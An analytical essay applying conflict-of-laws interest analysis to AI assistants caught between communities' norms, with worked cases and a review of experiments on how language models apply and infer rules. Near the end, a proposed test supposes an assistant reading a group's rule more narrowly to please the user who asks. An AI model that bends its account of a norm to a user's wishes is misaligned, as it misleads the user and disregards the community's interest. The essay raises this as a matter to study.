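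X has an interest if Sam, the speaker, belongs to X, and Y has one if Dana, the recorder, belongs to Y. One of the communities also hosts the platform that carries the call, but neither norm's purpose depends on which one. Sam, Dana and the platform can each belong to X or Y, which makes eight cases. In two of them, all three belong to the same community, so there is no choice between norms to make. The other six are mixed.

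| Speaker | Recorder | Platform | Communities with an interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | Y | X | False conflict, consent needed |
| X | Y | X | Both | True conflict |
| X | Y | Y | Both | True conflict |
| Y | X | X | Neither | Unprovided-for case |
| Y | X | Y | Neither | Unprovided-for case |
| Y | Y | X | Y | False conflict, no consent needed |

There are two cases of each kind. An assistant that always followed the platform's norm, as territorial courts followed the law of the place of injury, would get both false conflicts wrong. It would let one member of X secretly record another because they met on Y's platform, and it would make two members of Y follow a norm that protects neither of them.

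As with the sixteen versions of Sarah Pratt's guarantee, the count depends on the purposes behind the norms. X's members might think that nobody anywhere should be secretly recorded, and Y's members might think that everybody should be free to keep a record. X's norm might also exist to make X's platform a safe place for anyone to talk.

| Whom X's norm protects | Whom Y's norm protects | False | True | Unprovided-for |
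|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's speakers | Y's recorders | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Every speaker | Y's recorders | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Every speaker | Every recorder | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Anyone speaking on X's platform | Y's recorders | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The people and the calls are the same in every row, but the share of clashes that the method dissolves ranges from none to half. The last row has the same totals as the first, but four of the six cases have changed category. For example, when Dana, a member of Y, records Sam, a member of X, on Y's platform, the conflict is now false because Sam has left the space that X protects.

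Reading X's norm as protecting every speaker raises the number of false conflicts from two to three, but X's norm then governs all three. On the narrower reading, each community's norm governs one of the two. A community can therefore win cases just by claiming that its norm protects everyone. Before accepting such a claim, the assistant's developer should look for evidence that X's members object when outsiders record one another.

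Suppose the narrower readings are right, and that Sam belongs to X and Dana to Y. Both communities have an interest, so the assistant must compare what each would lose. Asking Sam for permission to record takes a few seconds, and if he agrees, Dana gets her record. Recording him secretly would defeat X's purpose entirely. So the assistant should ask him, for much the same reasons that the Supreme Court of California gave in *Kearney*.

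If Sam refuses, Y loses more, because Dana has to rely on written notes or end the call. Notes still serve part of the purpose of Y's norm, though, whereas recording Sam against his will would completely defeat the purpose of X's. The comparison is closer if Dana believes that Sam is about to threaten her, because asking would warn him and she would lose the evidence. California's own statute lets people secretly record a conversation to gather evidence of extortion or bribery. The conflict is still a true one, but Y's loss may now be greater than X's. An assistant can rarely check a suspicion like Dana's, so it has good reason not to start recording secretly on her word alone.

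The assistant also has to find out what counts as consent. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent that joins video meetings under its own name, with its own video tile. Its designers count joining a meeting after learning about the agent as consent. That may satisfy X if its members mainly object to secrecy. It is less convincing if they object to being recorded against their will, because an employee can't easily leave a manager's meeting.

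Meeting assistants have a built-in tendency to overlook people like Sam, who is heard in the recording while Dana gives the instructions. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that serve one user but also affect others. They point out that standard chat formats have a single "user" role for human input, and that an assistant may treat a third party's speech as the user's own.

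Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* reports that the people suing Otter.ai, which makes a note-taking tool, attended meetings but had no account with the company. In August 2026 a federal judge in California let their claims about eavesdropping and voice data collection proceed. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reported that the judge also found several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy. A suit filed in July against a competitor, Granola, alleges that the company deliberately designed its software so that users need not tell everyone on the call, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*.

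Such laws bind Dana whatever X and Y think, and Bloomberg Government advises telling everyone and getting their consent. Y's norm allows recording without consent but doesn't require it, so asking breaks neither norm. For most calls, the assistant can therefore ask everybody and skip the sorting. The categories matter when somebody refuses, or when asking would itself do harm.

If the assistant does need to sort the case, it should first ask Dana who will be on the call and which communities they belong to. If Sam belongs to Y, for instance, the apparent true conflict is a false one. Larger calls are more likely to produce true conflicts, because one speaker from X is enough to give X an interest. If one person in five belongs to X, and Dana belongs to Y, a call with one other person has a 20% chance of being a true conflict. With five other people, chosen independently, the chance is 1 −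 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

### A dinner for guests of several faiths

Marta is planning a Friday dinner and asks an AI assistant for a menu. Her Jewish guest eats only kosher meat and her Muslim guest only halal meat, each of which requires a particular method of slaughter. Her Sikh guest belongs to the Khalsa, the community of initiated Sikhs, whose code forbids meat from animals killed by such ritual methods. Her Catholic guest eats no meat on Fridays.

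Each of these rules concerns what the religion's own followers eat, even though the rules seem impossible to combine. A rule's purpose may be obedience to God, self-discipline or loyalty to a community, but whether it is served depends only on what those followers eat. The Catholic guest's abstinence doesn't restrict what the Muslim guest is served, nor does the Khalsa's code restrict what the Jewish guest eats. These clashes are therefore all false conflicts, as long as each guest can have a separate plate.

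History gives some support to this reading of the rules. *Food-Related Interaction Among Christians, Muslims, and Jews* (Freidenreich, 2013) describes how medieval rabbis declared large parts of a cow's hindquarters forbidden and butchers sold that meat to Christians. Jews and Christians both recognised that without these sales, kosher meat would be too expensive for Jews to buy. Jewish communities would hardly have relied on this trade if they had thought it wrong for everyone to eat the forbidden cuts.

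Now suppose Marta wants to serve one lamb stew to the whole table, so the guests' rules apply to the same animal. Kosher lamb may suit the Jewish and Muslim guests, since Jewish law requires a Jewish slaughterer and Sunni law, as Freidenreich explains, lets Muslims eat what Jews and Christians have slaughtered. But the Sikh guest cannot eat it, and the other two cannot eat any meat that the Sikh guest can. This is a true conflict because more than one community has a purpose at stake in how the lamb was slaughtered.

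The Jewish and Muslim guests might not agree either. Freidenreich mentions that someone asked Shelomo Ibn Adret, a rabbi in Barcelona who died in 1310, whether Jews working in a Muslim butchery could face Mecca when they slaughtered animals, as their Muslim customers wanted. Both the questioner and Ibn Adret disapproved. Neither community minded the other having its own way of slaughtering, but here the same slaughter had to satisfy both.

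Comparing losses doesn't help Marta much, because whichever lamb she buys, at least one guest can't eat it. But no guest's religion requires her to serve lamb. A vegetable stew avoids the question of slaughter, and the Catholic guest can eat it on a Friday. The conflict depended on Marta wanting to serve a single meat dish, and the assistant should point this out before ranking the guests' rules.

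The assistant should also suggest that Marta ask her guests what they eat, because their religions don't reliably predict it. Medieval Muslims bought wine from Christians despite the Islamic prohibition on alcohol, and monks drank wine made by Jews although the Church prohibited it. Other guests are stricter than a host might guess. Some Jews will not eat a dish fit for a formal meal if non-Jews cooked it entirely by themselves, even if every ingredient is kosher, so the vegetable stew may not suit every guest.

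Users often mention such constraints late. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations in which a user reveals them gradually. In one, a Malaysian Chinese father asks for help negotiating with a hotel over his child's wedding. He mentions "ritual items" in his second message. In his third, he explains that they include incense and an altar, and complains that the assistant has overlooked fire safety. If the assistant had asked what the items were, it would have found the clash one step earlier.

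Marta's clashes would change category if a guest's rule also covered what other people did at the table. Suppose the Muslim guest will not sit where anyone is drinking, and another guest's family always opens a shared meal with a toast in wine. Separate glasses wouldn't solve this, and both families have a purpose at stake. Some religious rules have gone further and restricted the meal itself. Medieval church authorities forbade Christians to share meals with Jews or Muslims, for fear of weakening the Christian faith. The rabbis' ban was narrower and covered meals likely to encourage relationships that might end in mixed marriages. Because the rabbis limited their ban by its purpose, an outside analyst has less to guess.

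### A forum post for a newsletter

Members of an online forum for mushroom hunters must post their finds in a fixed format, with headings for the species, the habitat, the exact location and how certain they are of the identification. Priya, who is not a member, asks an AI assistant to summarise one of these posts for her village newsletter, which prints no item longer than 50 words.

The forum's format lets members search old posts and compare finds. A summary in a village newsletter doesn't enter the forum's records, so it doesn't interfere with either use. The newsletter's word limit keeps it to one page, and a long item with headings would defeat that purpose. Only the newsletter has an interest in the layout, so the conflict is false and the assistant can write two plain sentences. Being the source of the post gives the forum no more of an interest than State B had in a boat that happened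 to be on its side of the lake.

The answer would probably be the same if the headings were in an arbitrary order, because members learn nothing about one another's rule-following from a newsletter they don't read.

However, a format can combine several norms with different purposes, and Currie's first step is to separate them. The heading for certainty may be meant to stop people from eating something poisonous. A villager who reads that a mushroom is edible runs the same risk as a forum member, so if the norm is meant to protect anyone who relies on a post, its purpose applies to the newsletter too. Saving space still matters in the newsletter, so this is a true conflict, but it is easy to resolve because "probably" adds only one word and leaving it out could lead to a reader's liver failure.

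The location heading needs a third answer. Forum members may share exact locations on the understanding that outsiders won't learn them, because crowds would strip the site. Printing the location would defeat that purpose, and the newsletter's word limit does not require it. Only the forum has an interest here, so the assistant should leave the location out. One request has produced a false conflict in the newsletter's favour, a small true conflict and a false conflict in the forum's favour.

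The person who wrote the post is a non-user, Chen and colleagues' term for someone who doesn't operate the assistant but whose information it handles. Priya can't be expected to know the writer's wishes. The assistant should ask her whether the post is public and whether the forum restricts reposting. If she doesn't know, it can read the forum's published rules. If the rules don't cover locations, it can name the nearest town instead.

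The assistant should also ask whether the summary will appear anywhere else. If Priya decides to publish it only on the forum, the assistant should add the headings, because the forum's format now serves its purpose and the newsletter's limit no longer does. If she wants to use one text in both places, both rules serve their purposes and the conflict over layout becomes a true conflict. An AI assistant can easily write two versions, so she doesn't have to choose between the layouts.

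### A private picture of Muhammad

Leo, who is not a Muslim, belongs to a drawing club whose members believe that anyone may draw any historical figure. The club has this norm so that members can learn by drawing. Leo asks an AI image generator for a picture of Muhammad to keep in his private notebook. Many Muslims believe that nobody should make such a picture.

On a members-only reading, the prohibition binds only Muslims. Fatih Alev, the head of a Danish Islamic organisation, took this view after the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, according to International Business Times UK's *After Charlie Hebdo cartoons, Danish Imam claims it is acceptable to depict Mohammed*. Leo is not a Muslim, so applying the prohibition to him wouldn't serve its purpose. Only the club has an interest, so the conflict is false and the assistant can make the picture.

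On a universal reading, the prohibition covers pictures by anyone, and some Muslims have applied it to non-Muslim institutions. The US Supreme Court's courtroom has a marble frieze of great lawgivers that includes Muhammad. In 1997, sixteen Muslim groups asked for his face to be erased, according to The Conversation's *Why there's opposition to images of Muhammad*. They argued that a sculpture was more likely than a painting to attract improper veneration. If their concern extends to private notebooks, Leo's request affects the purposes of both norms and creates a true conflict.

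Interest analysis cannot settle whether the prohibition on images covers only Muslims or everyone, because that disagreement is already part of the disagreement about the prohibition's purpose. The usual explanation is that images may lead people into idolatry, but the purpose could be to keep Muslims from idolatry or to keep everyone from it. Both purposes explain equally well why Muslims avoid such images among themselves, just as a law against wives' guarantees could be meant for Massachusetts wives or for all wives.

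A further difficulty is that precautionary rules deliberately cover some harmless cases, since people are poor judges of which cases are harmless. The notes to *Fatwa Concerning the United States Supreme Courtroom Frieze* (al-Alwani, 2000) explain two terms from Islamic legal reasoning. The *illah* is the underlying cause of a ruling, which jurists use to extend the ruling to other cases, and it plays much the same role as purpose in Currie's analysis. *Sadd al-dhari'ah* is the precautionary step of closing off something lawful because it could lead to something unlawful. The Conversation similarly describes a long-standing fear that owning religious images is a "slippery slope" towards worshipping them. Leo's certainty that he will never worship the picture therefore wouldn't necessarily exempt him.

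Experts within Islam also disagree on the matter. Al-Alwani chaired the Fiqh Council of North America, a body of Islamic jurists, and wrote his fatwa in response to the dispute over the frieze, according to the *Guest Editors Introduction* to the journal that published it. Gallagher, in *The Prophet Muhammad at the U.S. Supreme Court*, reproduces a news report that a leading scholar of Islamic law had called the sculpture an honour from non-Muslims. That view conflicts with the position of the sixteen groups, although approving a respectful carving in a courtroom does not mean approving every picture by a non-Muslim. Smarthistory's *Images of the Prophet Muhammad* concludes that no single judgment could cover the beliefs of all Muslims, past or present. An assistant that picked one reading because it made Leo's request easier would be taking a side in a religious argument.

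The prohibition may also be meant to protect Muslims from insult. Fox News' *Islam forbids visual portrayals of Muhammad* describes depictions by Muslims as sinful and depictions by non-Muslims as an extreme insult. An insult normally needs an audience, and nobody sees a picture in a closed notebook. Intention matters too. Elias, quoted in the University of Pennsylvania's Omnia, holds that Muslims usually respond to the intentions behind a religious image rather than to a rule. If preventing insult is the prohibition's only purpose, Leo's picture is a false conflict as long as it stays private.

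Given these purposes, the assistant should ask what the picture is for, who will see it, and whether Leo is making it for anyone else. If he plans to post it online to mock believers, the purpose of preventing insult is at stake and the conflict becomes a true one. Even on the members-only reading, there is a true conflict if Leo is Muslim or if a Muslim friend will help him make the picture.

If none of that applies, the assistant can look for an answer that suits both sides. The groups that objected to the frieze suggested that veiling the face would be enough. Drawing a veiled figure would let Leo practise robes and posture and would still largely serve the club's purpose, though some believers would reject even that. The Supreme Court did not alter its frieze, but it changed the information sheet to describe Muhammad as a prophet and explain that the figure does not resemble him.

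If Leo insists on a face, the assistant needs a principle from outside the method. It could presume that a community's norms govern only its own members and spaces, and make the picture, or it could follow a developer's rule against such images and decline. The presumption is the better default for a private notebook, because it lets Leo draw without requiring any Muslim to draw or see the picture. The assistant should tell him that this is its own working rule and not present it as the correct interpretation of Islam.

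## What experiments show about AI systems doing this analysis

The assistant in those four cases had an easy job because we had supplied most of the facts and purposes. A real assistant has to apply a stated rule for choosing between norms and learn which norms a community enforces, often from hints alone. It also has to judge whether a norm's purpose is engaged, meaning that following the norm in the case at hand would serve that purpose. In experiments, recent models have been excellent at applying a stated rule and poor at learning unstated norms. They have also weighed purposes much as people do, but in those experiments they were told what the purpose was.

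### Applying a stated rule

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave a choice-of-law case to GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. Klerman and Spamann (2024) had earlier given the same case to 61 US federal judges. In the case, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a crash while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so $500,000 depends on which state's law applies.

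The two friends live in one of these states and crash in the other. Rodgers then moves to Wyoming or South Dakota, where Parker sues him. Wyoming judges must apply the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota follows the second Restatement, and Klerman and Spamann read the state's precedents as requiring the law of the parties' shared home state. They also varied which party deserved more sympathy, for example by making one of them a paramedic or a drug dealer. There were eight conditions in all, combining two forums, two accident sites and two sympathetic parties.

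| Forum | Crash | Shared home | Correct law | Judges correct, sympathetic plaintiff | Judges correct, sympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 100% | 75% |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 18% | 33% |

GPT-5 chose the correct law in all 200 runs, 25 for each condition. The judges chose it 52% of the time. (The judges' figures in the table average 61%, not 52%, because the conditions had unequal numbers of judges, about eight on average.) Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

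Among the other models Posner and Saran tested, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%, slightly below the judges.

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, always applying the law of the friends' shared home state. Currie's method would usually give the same answer. When two Nebraskans crash in Kansas, the facts closely match the boating accident on the lake, and there is no Kansas defendant for Kansas's cap to protect. But Wyoming's rule required a different answer, and nothing suggests that GPT-4.1's answers depended on the cap's purpose. Posner and Saran suspect a simple bias towards shared domicile.

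Posner and Saran hesitate to call the judges' other answers errors, because they doubt that the second Restatement allows only one answer here. One judge in the South Dakota condition preferred Kansas law because the friends had rented the car there and Parker had been treated there. Some judges may also have avoided a cap they thought unjust. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law, as Klerman and Spamann read it, required it in 46%. Posner and Saran leave open whether a model that never departs from the law is a better judge than a person who sometimes does. They add that 200 runs of one model show its average behaviour and are not comparable to the opinions of 200 judges.

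The experiment's main limitation as a test of interest analysis is that the task supplied the rule. GPT-5 received the earlier judge's findings, both sides' arguments and the full text of every source they cited. Under Wyoming law it only had to identify where the crash happened, and the South Dakota precedents pointed to the shared home. In one opinion GPT-5 concluded that Nebraska had "the greater interest in the measure of damages", but it inferred this from where the friends lived and where their relationship was centred, without discussing why Kansas had a cap. The experiment therefore shows that a good model can reliably follow a choice-of-law rule, which is useful if a developer can write one, but not that the model can work out what a law is for.

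### Learning what a community enforces

Wynn and colleagues tested whether AI agents can learn a community's norm by watching and taking part, since newcomers are seldom given a complete list of norms. In their experiment, three language models debate difficult exam questions. Two of them already follow a norm, such as including a lightning-bolt symbol in every message, and the third is a newcomer. If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response", and the newcomer loses the benefit of their reasoning. The newcomer mostly watches at first and joins in more often over 50 questions.

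The study used 48 arbitrary norms so that no model could rely on what it had learned in training. One norm requires every message to end with the invented word "klomble", another replaces "and" with "drendal", and a third requires the word "true" exactly twice.

Newcomers that could learn only from a record of their last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when they ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and their accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. The researchers then added a component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the other agents see it, and tried four designs for it. The simplest shows a model transcripts of the established agents and tells it to edit the draft to match. This design was the most reliable of the four and followed the norm about 61% of the time. The other three try to work out the norm first, for instance by comparing messages that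 got a useful reply with messages that didn't.

Part of this gain may come from the instructions. The newcomer's own instructions encouraged it to debate and to restart the discussion if others stopped replying, but did not mention a norm, whereas the prompts for at least three of the four components told a model to look for a hidden norm or shared pattern. A developer could easily give an assistant the same instruction, so the failure of memory alone is less worrying than it first appears.

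The researchers found a more serious problem when they gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. The components copied these habits along with the norm, and the components that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. In one run, the component correctly identified the norm, which was to include the lightning bolt, but also concluded that every message had to contain a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

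The researchers then added a downside to copying by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Children in comparable studies copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the AI agents kept copying. Their accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply, each by more than half even with the best model.

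Most of the models were small. The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B and the established agents were GPT-5 nano. For the added components, Wynn and colleagues report separate results for three models. Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. The stronger model's rate was nearly double the others', and today's leading models would probably do better. It is harder to predict whether they would also copy fewer habits, since better norm-following coincided with more copying. Wynn and colleagues argue that scale alone does not explain the weakness, but they would need results from much stronger models to establish that.

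An assistant with this weakness would make a mistake before it considered what purpose a norm serves. If it mistook one member's habit for a norm of the mushroom forum, it would find a clash with the newsletter where none exists. In a real community, a plausible purpose can help to distinguish norms from habits, because a heading that warns readers about poisonous species is more likely to be a norm than one member's favourite joke. This clue was missing from the experiment's norms, as it is from the "silly" rules that many real groups enforce.

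### Judging whether a purpose is engaged

Researchers first studied this ability in people. Awad, Levine and colleagues asked when someone may cut in line in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022). *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) used such cases to test language models. The cases vary in how long the person would delay the others, how badly off the person would be without cutting in, and whether cutting in defeats the function of the line. In one case, a customer bought an apple that turned out to be rotten. If the line exists to make everyone wait a fair turn, sending him to the back hardly serves that purpose, because he has already waited.

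*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) provides the most detailed recent evidence, from five experiments covering 13 models. One rule in the experiments bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. Someone in dirty boots violates both the rule's wording and its purpose, someone in brand-new shoes violates only the wording, someone with filthy bare feet violates only the purpose, and someone with clean bare feet violates neither. People and models rated how much they agreed that the person had broken the rule.

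In the first experiment, wording and purpose both affected the answers of the 115 people and all four models. To check that the models weren't repeating published results, the researchers wrote new cases and tested models whose training data ended before those cases existed. Wording and purpose again affected the answers, though both people and models gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases. Four newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, also gave ratings close to people's. The median correlation was about 0.91 and the lowest was 0.775.

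Interest analysis requires something slightly different from matching people's judgments, because people give a rule's wording considerable weight. In an experiment with yes-or-no answers, Claude 3 Opus found a violation in 89% to 98% of cases that violated only the wording, depending on whether the prompt imposed a time limit or a delay, but in only 18% to 24% of cases that violated only the purpose. An assistant that treated every violation of a norm's wording as an interest would find many conflicts that Currie would call false.

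In these experiments, the models judged whether someone had broken the rule. They might answer differently if asked whether anyone had a reason to object, because someone wearing new shoes may break the rule without dirtying the floor. Nunes and colleagues also found that longer reasoning made little difference to most models, though GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave the rule's purpose more weight when they reasoned longer.

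A larger gap is that every case stated the rule's purpose. The models had to judge whether new shoes would dirty a floor, but they didn't have to work out why the owner had banned shoes. If the ban was a mark of respect, new shoes would violate its purpose too. Each case also involved only one rule, with no second community that had a conflicting norm.

When nobody states a rule's purpose, models differ in how broadly they read the rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked five models whether responses complied with 56 rules. Most models tended to read the rules broadly, but this varied by model and rule, and the models disagreed about compliance on many rules. Under a broad reading, a community has an interest in more cases, so an assistant that reads rules broadly will report more true conflicts. This is the safer mistake because it doesn't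 override a norm unnoticed. But assistants built on different models could classify the same clash differently.

The way a developer presents a rule also affects the model's verdict. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared models' verdicts on a rule by itself with their verdicts on the same rule inside a full set. Depending on the model, verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount for between 64.9% and 78.9% of rules, almost always towards leniency. Some leniency may be justified, because one rule can create an exception to another. Still, the result gives developers a reason to take Currie's first step seriously and have the assistant examine the disputed norm separately before it reads the whole rulebook.

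An earlier paper, *Prompting from the bench* (2025), found that models' judgments about the ordinary meaning of legal language were unstable and only weakly related to people's, even for GPT-4. The better results on shoes and dogs may partly reflect newer models, but there is also little doubt about what the words mean in those cases.

An assistant also has to notice a clash before it can classify it. For *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 prompts that involve conflicting goals, disagreement between affected groups or missing information, and gave them to four models. Only 13.7% of the responses dealt with the difficulty fully, and 27.2% did so at least partly. This was a small pilot with invented prompts and a demanding standard. Bao and colleagues also cite research in which ChatGPT's cultural profile was a blend that matched no real population.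 An assistant that used such a blend to guess the purpose of a community's norm could attribute reasons to the community that none of its members hold.

Wynn and colleagues point out that most earlier research on norms in language models has tested what the models absorbed about a culture in training, or has treated the culture's norms as fixed. Knowing that people in a country generally take off their shoes indoors is useful, but it doesn't show whether a particular household does so for cleanliness or respect.

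### Whose rules should an AI system follow?

Some legal scholars and AI researchers want to design AI systems around legal rules and methods, which they call legal alignment. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) recognise that such a system needs to know which jurisdiction's law to follow. The candidates they list include the places where the system operates and where its servers, its developer or user, and the people affected by its actions are located. They would draw on established conflict-of-laws principles to choose among these, and they call for tests of how accurately systems identify the right jurisdiction.

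Testing an AI system on this analysis requires an agreed answer, which the established principles often don't provide. For example, a Wyoming judge and a South Dakota judge should reach opposite results about Beatrice Parker's crash. Each court has its own state's method to follow, but an AI system serving several states may have no forum state whose method it can use.

Interest analysis could help choose among the candidates, because a connection matters only if it is relevant to the law's purpose. The server's location probably matters for a law about where hospitals may store patients' records. A law against fraud concerns the people a system might deceive, so the server's location is irrelevant, like the boat's position on the lake.

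Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, suggests that developers could fine-tune AI systems to reflect each jurisdiction's laws or culture. He sees this as a way to avoid imposing a single set of values everywhere, but warns that it could teach systems the discriminatory values that some countries embrace. Local tuning also doesn't resolve a clash between two places. If Dana and Sam live under different norms about recording calls, assistants tuned to each place would give them conflicting answers.

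Boeglin considers several ways to fill the gaps in the law, including having the system follow the ethical views of the person or company it works for. If the system handled community norms the same way, Dana would decide whether to record Sam. Deferring to the user may be reasonable when a choice affects only the user, but the norms clash here because recording affects Sam too.

Developers' published rules offer some guidance. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires compliance with "applicable" laws and ranks its rules in a "chain of command". But "applicable" doesn't specify which laws apply, and most community norms aren't laws. The ranking settles conflicts between higher and lower rules, but the norms of a bereavement group and a medical forum aren't ranked against each other. Kolt and colleagues also note that the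 original constitution for Anthropic's Claude gave little help when its values conflicted, a problem the revised version is meant to fix. These provisions mainly concern a developer's own principles and don't explain how an assistant should compare the norms of two outside communities.

The Model Spec does contain one idea close to Currie's. One of its highest-ranked rules requires models to respect the letter and spirit of instructions. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* reports that this was one of three rules at that level that models judged more leniently as part of the full set of rules.

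### A test of the missing ability

None of these experiments measures whether an assistant can infer a norm's purpose from a community's conduct and then use that purpose to classify a clash between norms. Cases like the following could test this.

A parents' group has a rule against naming schools. The assistant receives the rule and ten past rulings by the group's moderators, but not the reason for the rule. The moderators removed a post that named a child's school and another that described only the uniform and the bus stop. They left up a post about a school that had closed in 1998. These rulings suggest the rule is meant to stop strangers from finding children.

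A member now asks the assistant to turn her post into a letter to the local newspaper. The newspaper requires letters to name any place they criticise, so that readers can check the complaint. The test changes one fact at a time:

- If the letter concerns her son's current school, both purposes are at stake and the conflict is true.
- If it concerns the school she attended as a child, which has since closed, only the newspaper's purpose is at stake and the conflict is false.
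- If she wants to add a photograph of her son in uniform at the school gate, the group's rule doesn't mention photographs, but its purpose applies.

Members of the group, including some who disagree with the moderators, should judge the cases before the assistant does. Their judgments serve as the correct answers for cases on which they largely agree. For the other cases, the test can check whether the assistant recognises that the norm's scope is disputed.

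The researchers should tell the assistant the rule's purpose in only half the runs. If it does well only when told the purpose, it has trouble finding purposes. If it does badly either way, it can't reliably tell when a purpose is engaged. The researchers should use unpublished cases, as Nunes and colleagues did, to rule out memorised answers. They could also have one moderator end every ruling with the same joke, to see whether the assistant mistakes a habit for a norm.

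Another comparison would vary who asks the assistant what the group's rule covers. In some runs, it would be the member, who is eager to have her letter published. In others, it would be a researcher with no stake in the answer. If the assistant reads the rule more narrowly for the member, it is letting her wishes shape its account of the group's purpose.

The score should count false clashes labelled as true separately from true clashes labelled as false. Suppose members consider 50 of 100 clashes false and 50 true, and two assistants sort them.

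| Assistant's answer | Members' answer | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False conflict | False conflict | 45 | 31 |
| False conflict | True conflict | 15 | 1 |
| True conflict | False conflict | 5 | 19 |
| True conflict | True conflict | 35 | 49 |

Both assistants are right 80% of the time, but A dismisses a community's real interest 15 times and B does so once. B raises 14 more needless concerns than A, though asking the user might resolve most of them. B is the better choice for an assistant that acts without consulting the communities.

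People from outside the group should take the same test. If they also do badly, the reason may be that ten rulings are too few for anyone to tell what the rule is for.
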